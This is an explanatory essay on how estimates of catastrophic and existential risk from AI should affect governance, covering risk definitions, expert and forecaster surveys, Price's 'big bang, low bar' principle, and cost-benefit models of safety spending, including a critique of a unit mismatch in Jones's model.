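# How the estimated size of AI catastrophic risk should affect AI governance

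## What does it mean to weigh AI policy by the size of the risk?

Governments regulate artificial intelligence (AI) for many reasons, from privacy to fraud. One concern, unlike the rest, is about a harm that has never happened: an AI system, or people using one, might cause a disaster that kills enormous numbers of people or even ends humanity. People who make or advise on AI policy estimate the probability of such a disaster at anywhere from well under 1% to 25% or more. Weighing policy by the size of the risk means letting that probability at least partly determine how much a government spends on prevention, what it forbids AI developers to do, and how sure it wants to be before it acts.

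Insurers reason this way about house fires, using long records of past fires. AI catastrophes have no such record, so their probabilities come from argument and expert judgement. Much of the disagreement is over whether public policy should give any weight to such estimates.

### Catastrophe, extinction and expected value

Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that causes mass death or comparable damage, but definitions set different thresholds. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the most powerful AI models, sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The federal definition of global catastrophic risk, in the U.S. Code (2022), covers only events large enough to significantly harm human civilisation "at the global scale". A chemical attack that killed or seriously injured 60 people could meet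 California's threshold and fall far short of the federal one, so an estimate of catastrophic risk is of little use unless its author states the threshold.

Existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a collapse from which the survivors never recover. The U.S. Code's definition covers only extinction. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, which announces an ethics paper, uses a wider definition that includes any outcome that would "permanently or drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. A forecaster who counts permanent subjugation to machines will give a higher estimate than one who counts only extinction, even if they agree on how likely each outcome is.

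Expected value is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. With outcomes worth v₁, v₂ and so on, and probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on:

EV = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that kills a million people, and otherwise nothing happens, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths. A government that goes by expected value alone will work as hard to remove that chance as to prevent 1,000 certain deaths. Many people find this reasonable when the chance is 1 in 1,000, but much less reasonable when the chance is 1 in a billion and the accident would kill everyone alive.

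Reducible risk is the part of a risk that a given policy could remove. Suppose the total risk is 1% and a law requiring outside tests of new models would lower it to 0.9%. The law's benefit depends on the 0.1 percentage points it removes, although headlines tend to report the full 1%. A large danger that nobody knows how to reduce therefore justifies little spending on reducing it, though it may justify a good deal of spending on finding out how. If a remedy is cheap, even a small danger can be enough to justify adopting it right away.

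### How a safety engineer reasons

Unlike expected-value reasoning, which starts from an estimate of the risk, safety-oriented reasoning starts from the worst credible outcomes. It keeps margins against them, and developers have to show that a system is safe even if nobody has proved that it causes harm. Airliners are a familiar example. In *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration describes one accepted approach for manufacturers seeking approval of an aircraft.

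An aircraft manufacturer must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, "regardless of its probability", and must design the aircraft so that no such failure is catastrophic. Catastrophic here means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, which is an even lower threshold than California's. The allowed probability of a failure then depends on how severe its effects would be. A failure that slightly increases the crew's workload may happen during the life of each aircraft. The FAA wants no catastrophic failure across the working life of every aircraft of the type, and translates this into odds of about one in a billion per flight hour. Designers also add safety margins for conditions that nobody foresaw. The manufacturer bears the burden of proving that the aircraft is safe.

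This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but it still takes probability into account. The FAA will disregard a single failure if it agrees that the failure is so physically implausible that it will never occur. For some equipment, such as that used in emergency evacuations, nobody can calculate the probability of failure because evacuations can go wrong in too many ways. In those cases, the agency requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of a probability test.

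It is less clear how well the method applies to AI. Engineers can list the parts of an aircraft and work out what happens when each one breaks. Even in aviation, this becomes harder as aircraft rely more on software. In 1998 an FAA working group worried that the usual analysis might not cover complex, highly integrated systems, and regulators now also check how the manufacturer developed and verified them. The method is harder still to apply to a large AI model, because its behaviour comes from training rather than from parts that engineers can list.

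### Attention, amount and doubt

An estimate of risk might govern three different decisions, and people in this debate often slide from one to another without noticing.

The least demanding response to a possible danger is to give it attention, for example by commissioning a study or hiring someone who understands the technology. Even this leaves less time for other problems, since ministers and legislators can attend to only so many. In May 2023 a large group of AI scientists and executives signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* that a global priority should be urgent as well as important, and pointed to the pandemic and the nuclear danger from the war in Ukraine as threats that had already arrived. That is a fair challenge to a claim on the world's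 attention. They also argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres at once. But this second argument concerns a far more drastic response than attention, and someone can think that a 1 in 1,000 danger deserves serious study without thinking that it justifies closing an industry.

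The exact estimate of AI risk matters when deciding how much money and restriction the danger justifies. Research on dangerous viruses offers a precedent. During a dispute over experiments with H5N1 influenza, the US government sponsored an evaluation that quantified the risks but described the benefits only in words, so officials could not compare the two numerically. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) proposed converting the risk estimate into a sum of money and adding it to the cost of the research. The estimate could come from a central assessment, or from insurers if the law required researchers to buy liability cover. Under such a scheme, an estimate that is ten times too high makes the research look far more expensive than it is.

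Even a perfect estimate of the risk would not settle how much to do about it, because people differ in how much risk they will tolerate. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* gives the example of air safety, where regulators deciding how much to spend on preventing crashes should take account of how much risk passengers tolerate. The expert reviewers in that study disagreed substantially about both the risks of the biology projects they reviewed and how to manage those risks.

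Doubt, the hardest of the three, raises the question of how strong the evidence must be before a government acts. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) follows another philosopher, Heather Douglas, in answering that it depends on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room treats many healthy people as possible heart attack patients because sending one real patient home is much worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is considered worse.

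Restricting AI too much or too little can do serious harm. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor take the example of restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. They ask whether a government can persuade the people and companies who would benefit from such models to give them up because of a speculative future risk. They argue that a government owes more explanation when a policy imposes a heavy burden, and still more when that burden falls unevenly. They object to basing public policy on risk forecasts, but not to academic forecasting or companies' private use of forecasts. Their method is closer to Price's than it seems, since both ask for the strongest evidence where a mistake would do the most harm, though they have different mistakes in mind.

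### What a probability has to come with

An estimate of the risk from AI doesn't mean much without a time horizon. Two advisers who put the risk at 10% and 1% may roughly agree, if the first is talking about a century and the second about a decade. A steady risk of 1% per decade adds up to 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, over a century.

The definition of the harm matters even more. At a probability of 1 in 100, an incident that kills 51 people, just enough to meet California's definition, amounts to about half an expected death, while one that kills all eight billion people amounts to 80 million.

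The US statute that defines existential risk also requires a report to Congress every ten years, with expert estimates of cumulative risk "in the next 30 years" that give likelihood and consequences separately. The resulting study, RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, covers AI alongside dangers such as asteroids and nuclear war. It gives likelihoods only "where feasible" and considers whether each risk will change over the next decade.

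People quoting a risk estimate most often leave out its assumption about future precautions. A forecaster might say 1% because they expect governments to impose strict controls in time. If a minister reads that 1% as a reason to drop the controls, the forecast no longer applies and the true risk may be several times higher. Conversely, an estimate that assumes nobody will react to warning signs will overstate the risk if people do react. Estimates are more useful for policy when they give the risk both with and without a given measure, because the difference is the reducible risk.

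### Price's "big bang, low bar"

The best-known rule for deciding whether a risk deserves attention comes from Price, who presents it as common knowledge in safety work: the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thinks people forget this because it lacks a catchphrase like "correlation is not causation", and suggests "big bang, low bar".

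Two articles from the summer of 2023 prompted the paper. In an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", the editors of *Nature* dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and suggested that these narratives benefited technology firms. A week later, the *Washington Post* called the danger "a purely hypothetical risk" and quoted critics who thought the claims sounded more like religion than research. Price and Connelly urged *Nature* to reconsider in the first version of their reply, *Nature and the Machines* (2023). That October, *Nature* published their letter, *AI governance must deal with long-term risks as well* (2023).

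Price argues that dismissing an existential danger requires much more certainty than taking it seriously, because wrongly dismissing it would do vastly more harm. Price does not argue that the risk is high, only that *Nature*'s editors could not have assembled the expertise needed to dismiss it. Price cites the Space Shuttle *Challenger* disaster as a warning. Engineers at the company that supplied the seals on the shuttle's booster rockets warned against launching in freezing weather. NASA officials were openly disdainful of the warning, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and seven people died. NASA's management had been aiming for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman asked afterwards put the chance at about 1 in 100.

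The *Challenger* story is a slightly biased example, because people remember the warnings that came true. Price also concedes that the engineers had designed the parts they were worried about, which gave them a kind of authority that nobody has about a machine not yet built. Some object that there are no objective probabilities for AI. Price replies that *Challenger* had no large statistical trials behind it either, and that rough expert judgement is all anyone ever has for new risks. That seems right, though it supports listening to the experts more than it supports their particular numbers. Price grants that the rule could forbid almost anything if someone alleges a big enough disaster, but thinks this worry is irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

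The principle sets a threshold for which dangers deserve attention, but not how much a government should spend on those that meet it. Price says that it bears on how society divides its time and money, but names no sum. The closest Price comes to a number is a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Price takes this limit from commercial aviation, where roughly 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year work out to about one accident per 10 million flights.

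That figure is a risk per flight and has no time horizon, and it is unclear whether the AI equivalent of a flight is a year, a new model or a single training run. Price also treats it both as a limit on acceptable risk and as a threshold for taking the risk seriously. A government that used 1 in 10 million as its limit might have to stop AI development even if it relied on a forecaster who thought the risk was fairly low, while a government that used it as a threshold for attention would only have to look into the risk.

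Many dangers also meet a low threshold. The U.S. Code lists severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change among the threats that officials should assess, and Price's rule gives no way of ranking them. Price answers critics who want to deal with AI's present harms first by arguing that society can attend to both, and that splitting the work between rival camps wastes effort. That argument is persuasive about attention, but a finance ministry with one budget to divide still has to choose between them.

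### Three levels of risk

The table below shows what changes as the estimated risk rises, using three round figures: 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000. Each is the chance of a catastrophe from AI over the next ten years if governments add no further precautions. Anyone using these figures also has to specify the harm, and the last column assumes the extreme case, in which all eight billion people die.

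| Chance over ten years | Chance per year, if steady | Chance over a century, if steady | Expected deaths over ten years if everyone would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10 | 80 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 | 8 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 10 million | about 1 in 100,000 | 8,000 |

The 1 in 100 level is well within the range that people in the policy debate quote. A sceptic who thinks the danger is real but remote might say 1 in 1,000, and someone who finds it close to fanciful might say 1 in 1,000,000. If Price's limit of 1 in 10 million is yearly, even the 1 in 1,000,000 estimate is right at that limit.

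## How large is the risk thought to be?

One of the more carefully specified estimates comes from a standing panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's ninth round of answers, collected between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute defines a catastrophe as any event, directly due to AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. A 2% chance by 2050, spread evenly, is about 0.8% per decade.

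Estimates of the risk depend heavily on how fast AI improves. The institute described a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. With slow progress, the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. With rapid progress, the figures for the same years were 1%, 5% and 10%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that fast progress raises the risk because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt.

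The institute also collects forecasts from AI models. Its dashboard, launched in September 2026, takes the median forecast of four leading models, which each search the web and read sources before answering, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). On 10 September, the median chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity was 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. For 2050, the models ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), compared with the human experts' 2%.

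*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures. In late 2025, researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts by the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The experts separately estimated the chance that each of 24 kinds of AI risk would end in catastrophe within the next five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. For 18 of the 24, they put the chance above 10%. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design.

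The threshold for catastrophe in that study was far lower, though. An outcome counted if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Saeri and colleagues also report averages rather than medians, and a few very high answers can pull an average up. They warn that some experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses, and that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

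### AI researchers and company insiders

AI experts and superforecasters already disagreed about the risk in a 2022 forecasting tournament, which used the same threshold for catastrophe, the death of a tenth of humanity. The experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%, while the superforecasters put them at 2.1% and 0.38%, according to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*

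The most widely quoted survey is the one that Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have run since 2016. They ask AI researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no deadline. The median answer was 5% in 2023. In the newest round, carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median was 10% and the average was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The analysis covered 1,580 researchers, and about 10% of those invited had replied. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 AI models and also got a median of 10%, probably because the models' answers reflect what people have written, including the earlier surveys.

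*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. This appears to be a poll by the news site Cybernews, whose figures match. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, Cybernews questioned 103 people online between 1 and 9 October, all of whom had published or contributed to AI research. More than four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to an AI catastrophe this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, which does not say how severe an event must be to count as a catastrophe.

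People who work on AI safety tend to give higher figures. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports that 59 people at a summit on existential security in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. One reader commented that people who expect advanced AI to be far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders. When a survey asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, according to RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. That is compatible with the 10% median, because someone can think a disaster fairly likely and still worry more about disinformation.

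Personal estimates of the risk made headlines in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger was giving a personal view, not the company's, and considers the risk from today's models low, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

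Hinton had earlier put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists higher figures, including about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Williams's figure assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

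The table runs roughly from the lowest bar for harm to the highest.

| Who, and when | Harm | Horizon | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting panel's experts, May–June 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | By 2050 | 62% |
| 272 Delphi experts, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | Five years | Over 10% for each of 18 risks; highest 21.5% |
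| 103 researchers in the Cybernews poll, October 2026 | "Catastrophe", no threshold given | This century | Over four in ten say at least 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | 25% |
| Forecasting panel's experts, May–June 2026 | Over 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.3% / 2% / 5% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | At least 10% of humanity dies | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.47% / 6% / 12.3% |
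| Tournament, 2022: AI experts / superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity dies | By 2100 | 12% / 2.1% |
| 1,580 AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None given | Median 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | By 2100 | Median 25% |
| Tournament, 2022: AI experts / superforecasters | Extinction | By 2100 | 3% / 0.38% |
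| Hubinger, September 2026 | All humans die | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | All humans die | Ten years | About 10% |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions?

Estimates from the Delphi study and the forecasting panel may differ so much partly because they concern different amounts of harm. The Delphi experts gave a single kind of risk a 21.5% chance within five years, about seventy times the panel's 0.3% by 2030. But the panel's median expert gave a 62% chance by 2050 to a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. That is 31 times the 2% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity by the same date, and the two questions differed only in the amount of harm.

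The experts also thought that if such an event happened, there was a 25% chance it would be by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives roughly a 16% chance by 2031, close to the Delphi figures for the most severe risks. The comparison is rough, because 50 deaths is far fewer than a million and the Delphi experts rated overlapping risks one at a time. Still, most of the seventyfold gap seems to come from different definitions of catastrophe.

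The time horizon matters nearly as much. The panel's estimate for the loss of a tenth of humanity is about 17 times higher for 2100 than for 2030. On the dashboard of AI models, the chance by 2100 is more than a thousand times the chance within 12 months, so an advocate and a sceptic could quote the same dashboard on the same day and seem to disagree widely about the risk. The AI Impacts figure has no time horizon, so converting it into a risk per year requires guessing what period the researchers had in mind.

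People also tend to drop the definition when they repeat a number. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, summarised the AI Impacts survey as roughly a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". The researchers' 10% also covered outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future. Even the Forecasting Research Institute describes Amodei's 25% as a chance of human extinction, but Axios, to which he gave the figure, reports only the vaguer phrase.

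### Where people really disagree

In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 22 people who disagreed about AI how likely it was to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute defined this as either extinction or a collapse in which, for a million years, the population stays below one million or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, so differences in definition or time horizon can't explain any of this gap of more than 160 times.

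The AI Impacts survey shows a similar split within one profession. Kauk reports that 1,321 researchers answered the same question in 2023, and the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. Some of them may have had different time spans in mind, but that is unlikely to explain such a wide range.

Hubinger's estimate also conflicts with the forecasting panel's. More than 10% in a decade is at least 12 times the panel's rate of about 0.8% per decade, and Hubinger was talking about everyone dying, which should be less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. Part of the disagreement may be about speed. In the rapid-progress scenario, a straight line between the panel's figures for 2030 and 2050 gives a risk of about 2% by 2036, so someone who is sure of rapid progress should put the risk well above the panel's headline figure. Hubinger's estimate is still about five times higher than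 that 2%, even before allowing for the difference between a tenth of humanity dying and everyone dying.

### Forecasts that already assume a policy response

Because a low forecast may count on governments to act, the risk if they do nothing can be much higher, and simple algebra shows how much. Let q be the chance that governments adopt strong safety policy, r₁ the risk if they do, and r₀ the risk if they do not. The overall forecast P is then

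P = q × r₁ + (1 − q) × r₀

Suppose a forecaster puts the overall risk of AI catastrophe at 2% and thinks strong policy is as likely as not. If the policy would achieve nothing, the risk without it is also 2%. If the policy would remove the danger completely, the risk without it is 4%. If the forecaster is instead 90% sure that governments will act, the risk without the policy could be as high as 20%, because 10% of 20% is 2%. The more confident a forecaster is that governments will act, the less we can infer from the overall estimate about the risk if they don't.

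This can also make people who agree look as if they disagree. Williams's 70% applies only to a world without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Someone who accepted that figure but thought there was a 90% chance of regulation that would remove the danger would put the overall risk at 7%, which is lower than Hinton's estimate.

Some evidence suggests that the panel's figures include a policy response. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before an AI catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert also gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Blocking one release falls well short of strong safety policy, so that 50% should not be used as q. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government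 suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count as restricting a release because both models were already out.

Saeri and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having their experts rate every risk again, assuming that companies and governments adopt pragmatic precautions. The number of risks with more than a 10% chance of catastrophe fell from 18 to five, though all 24 stayed above 5%. Inequality and unemployment was among the five, at 11%, according to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*. The experts evidently believe that much of the risk can be reduced, but they expect plenty to remain even if governments act.

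## How much spending would the risk justify?

Economists estimate the value of reducing road crashes and air pollution by putting a price on the lives saved, and a few have now tried the same method on precautions that could lower AI risk. The two calculations below count only people who are alive now or soon will be. Counting all future generations would raise the estimates enormously.

### The value of a statistical life

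The value of a statistical life is the total that many people would pay for small cuts in risk that together prevent one death on average. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The value of a statistical life in that group is therefore $10 million, although nobody in the group has agreed to die for that sum.

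Governments get these figures by asking people what they would pay, or by watching what they do. People buy smoke alarms and bicycle helmets, and workers demand extra pay for dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wages. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*

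These figures come from small risks to individuals, so they may not apply to a catastrophe. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asks whether human extinction is equivalent to the deaths of all individuals added together. If it is worse, as many people would say, the method gives too low an answer. People's ability to pay is also limited. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the US economy produces per person in a year.

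### Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They propose a package of US measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, and expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit then follows in four steps:

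1. The world will have fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5 in 9. A cut of 0.1 percentage points in the chance of catastrophe lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
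4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

So the package passes the cost-benefit test, even though they chose most of the inputs to make passing hard. About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone would be $517 billion of the $646 billion. They think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the reduction in risk. With that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, over 20 times the cost.

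The margin is smaller under another common method, which values years of healthy life instead of whole lives. At $100,000 per year of healthy life, the 0.1-point cut in risk is worth about $412 billion, barely more than the package costs. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, the package as a whole would fail a cost-benefit test, though Shulman and Thornley think many of its parts would still pass.

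The weakest input is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, they imagine a huge set of possible worlds that match what we know about ours, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but it is a judgement about the whole package, and most of the money has little to do with AI. Of the $319.6 billion in costs they itemise, about $300 billion is for pandemics and up to $10 billion is for AI safety and governance.

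The case for the pandemic measures hardly depends on the 0.1 percentage points. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so lowering the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures cost. There is no comparable record of AI disasters, so spending to reduce AI risk has to be justified separately.

### Does the $10 billion for AI pass?

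By Shulman and Thornley's figures, cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000, is worth $646 billion. Spending $10 billion would therefore break even if it cut the risk by about 1.5 in 100,000. Whether AI safety work could achieve that depends partly on how large the risk is to begin with.

| Chance of global catastrophe from AI over ten years | Value of removing all of it | Share of it that $10 billion must remove |
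|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $6.5 trillion | about 0.15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | $646 billion | about 1.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $646 million | more than all of it |

Shulman and Thornley start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 10% existential risk from AI over the next century, which is about 1 in 100 per decade if the risk is steady. At that level, spending a billion dollars a year is justified if it removes at least 1/650 of the risk, and it is hard to believe that competent research and testing on that budget would do less. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 per decade, the spending must remove at least 1/65 of it, which is still plausible, though someone could reasonably doubt it.

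If the risk is 1 in 1,000,000, no programme could justify spending $10 billion by reducing that risk alone, however effective it was. Even on more generous assumptions, where the catastrophe would kill everyone, each life is worth $11.8 million and the discount rate is 3%, eliminating the risk is worth only about $2.9 billion. A sceptic who puts the risk this low should still fund a small research programme, but not $10 billion of spending aimed only at preventing global catastrophe.

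Counting smaller disasters might change the sceptic's answer. Someone can think it nearly impossible for AI to kill 5 billion people and still worry that it will help somebody start a pandemic. If the $10 billion lowered the chance of one Covid-sized pandemic during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, that reduction alone would be worth $16 billion before discounting.

### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley test one package at one price, while the Stanford economist Charles Jones looks for the best amount to spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) begins with Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in lost economic activity in response to a disease that threatened to kill about 0.3% of people. If AI is at least that dangerous, similar spending might make sense.

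Jones puts limited weight on the comparison because the pandemic was short and nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. The economist Judith Chevalier, who wrote a comment on the paper, points out another difference in *Existential AI risk* (2025). People who stayed at home during the pandemic mostly protected themselves, and governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. But a country that prevents human extinction protects everyone, so it has less reason to pay.

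The model has a typical person who divides an income y between consumption c and spending on safety x. At the end of a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone or doesn't. The person chooses x to make this sum as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V, where c + x = y

Here u(c) is the satisfaction from consumption now, δ(x) is the chance of extinction after spending x, V is the value of the rest of life if the person survives, and β discounts the future. At the best level of spending, another dollar on safety adds as much expected value from future life as it removes in present satisfaction. Satisfaction falls faster and faster as consumption shrinks, so the best amount is never more than people have.

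Jones then needs to say how spending lowers the risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction φ of it, and each further dollar removes less than the last. The constant α sets how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is one half. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%. The baseline value of a life is $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year.

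With these inputs, Jones finds that the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. It drops to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% and rises to 23.2% if the risk is 2%. If the risk is 0.1%, optimal spending is zero, because the safety gained from even the first dollar is worth less than a dollar.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When Jones let the initial risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7% of GDP, and the share of runs in which the best amount was zero fell to 13%.

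### Do the costs and benefits use the same units?

These results are much higher than Jones's own inputs support. By the time the danger arrives, a 40-year-old will have about 30 years of life left instead of 40. After adjusting for this and discounting, Jones values the person's remaining life at about 120 years of consumption, which the model treats as equal to GDP. Removing all the removable risk, half a percentage point, is then worth 0.5% of 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs about 1.6 years' GDP, more than twice that benefit, and doesn't remove the whole half point.

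| Risk over ten years with no spending | Jones's best spending per year | Cost over ten years, in years of GDP | Value of the risk removed, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 8.3% of GDP | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 15.8% of GDP | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| 2% | 23.2% of GDP | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Discounting the later payments at Jones's rate of 1% a year lowers the costs by only about 5%.

The problem is a mismatch of units. In a footnote, Jones sets one year's GDP equal to a tenth of the income in a ten-year period, so spending is a share of ten years' income. But the paper uses 120 for the value of a life, which is in single years of consumption. In ten-year units it should be 12. This overstates the value of each life tenfold relative to the cost of saving it.

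With both sides in the same unit, the best spending is zero at the baseline risk of 1% and stays zero until the risk reaches about 2.4%. In Jones's equation, the risk and the value of life appear only multiplied together, so dividing either by ten has the same effect. The paper's answers therefore apply to risks ten times as high, and the best spending is 8.3% of GDP at a risk of 5% and 15.8% at 10%. The simulations have the same mismatch, and correcting it would make the best spending zero in most of the runs, instead of a third.

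The result still fails if the spending is read as a single payment, which is how Jones describes it in slides from August 2025 (a "one-time investment"). In the same slides, Jones repeats that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That quarter-point reduction is worth only 0.3 of a year's GDP. Even the first dollar of a single payment would buy safety worth only about 42 cents.

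Jones's introduction correctly spreads the value of avoiding a 1% risk, somewhat more than a year's GDP, over 10 to 20 years, which gives 5% to 10% of income a year. This estimate doesn't account for how well the spending works. The model's figure is higher, at 15.8%.

Later versions of the paper keep the main claim, and Jones writes in the abstract of the published chapter that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases considered. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school, Jones put this at more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). Neither of the economists who commented on the paper, Lashkari and Chevalier, mentions the mismatch. Lashkari questions the framework and some of the inputs, and Chevalier writes that the paper's core conclusion "seems incontrovertible".

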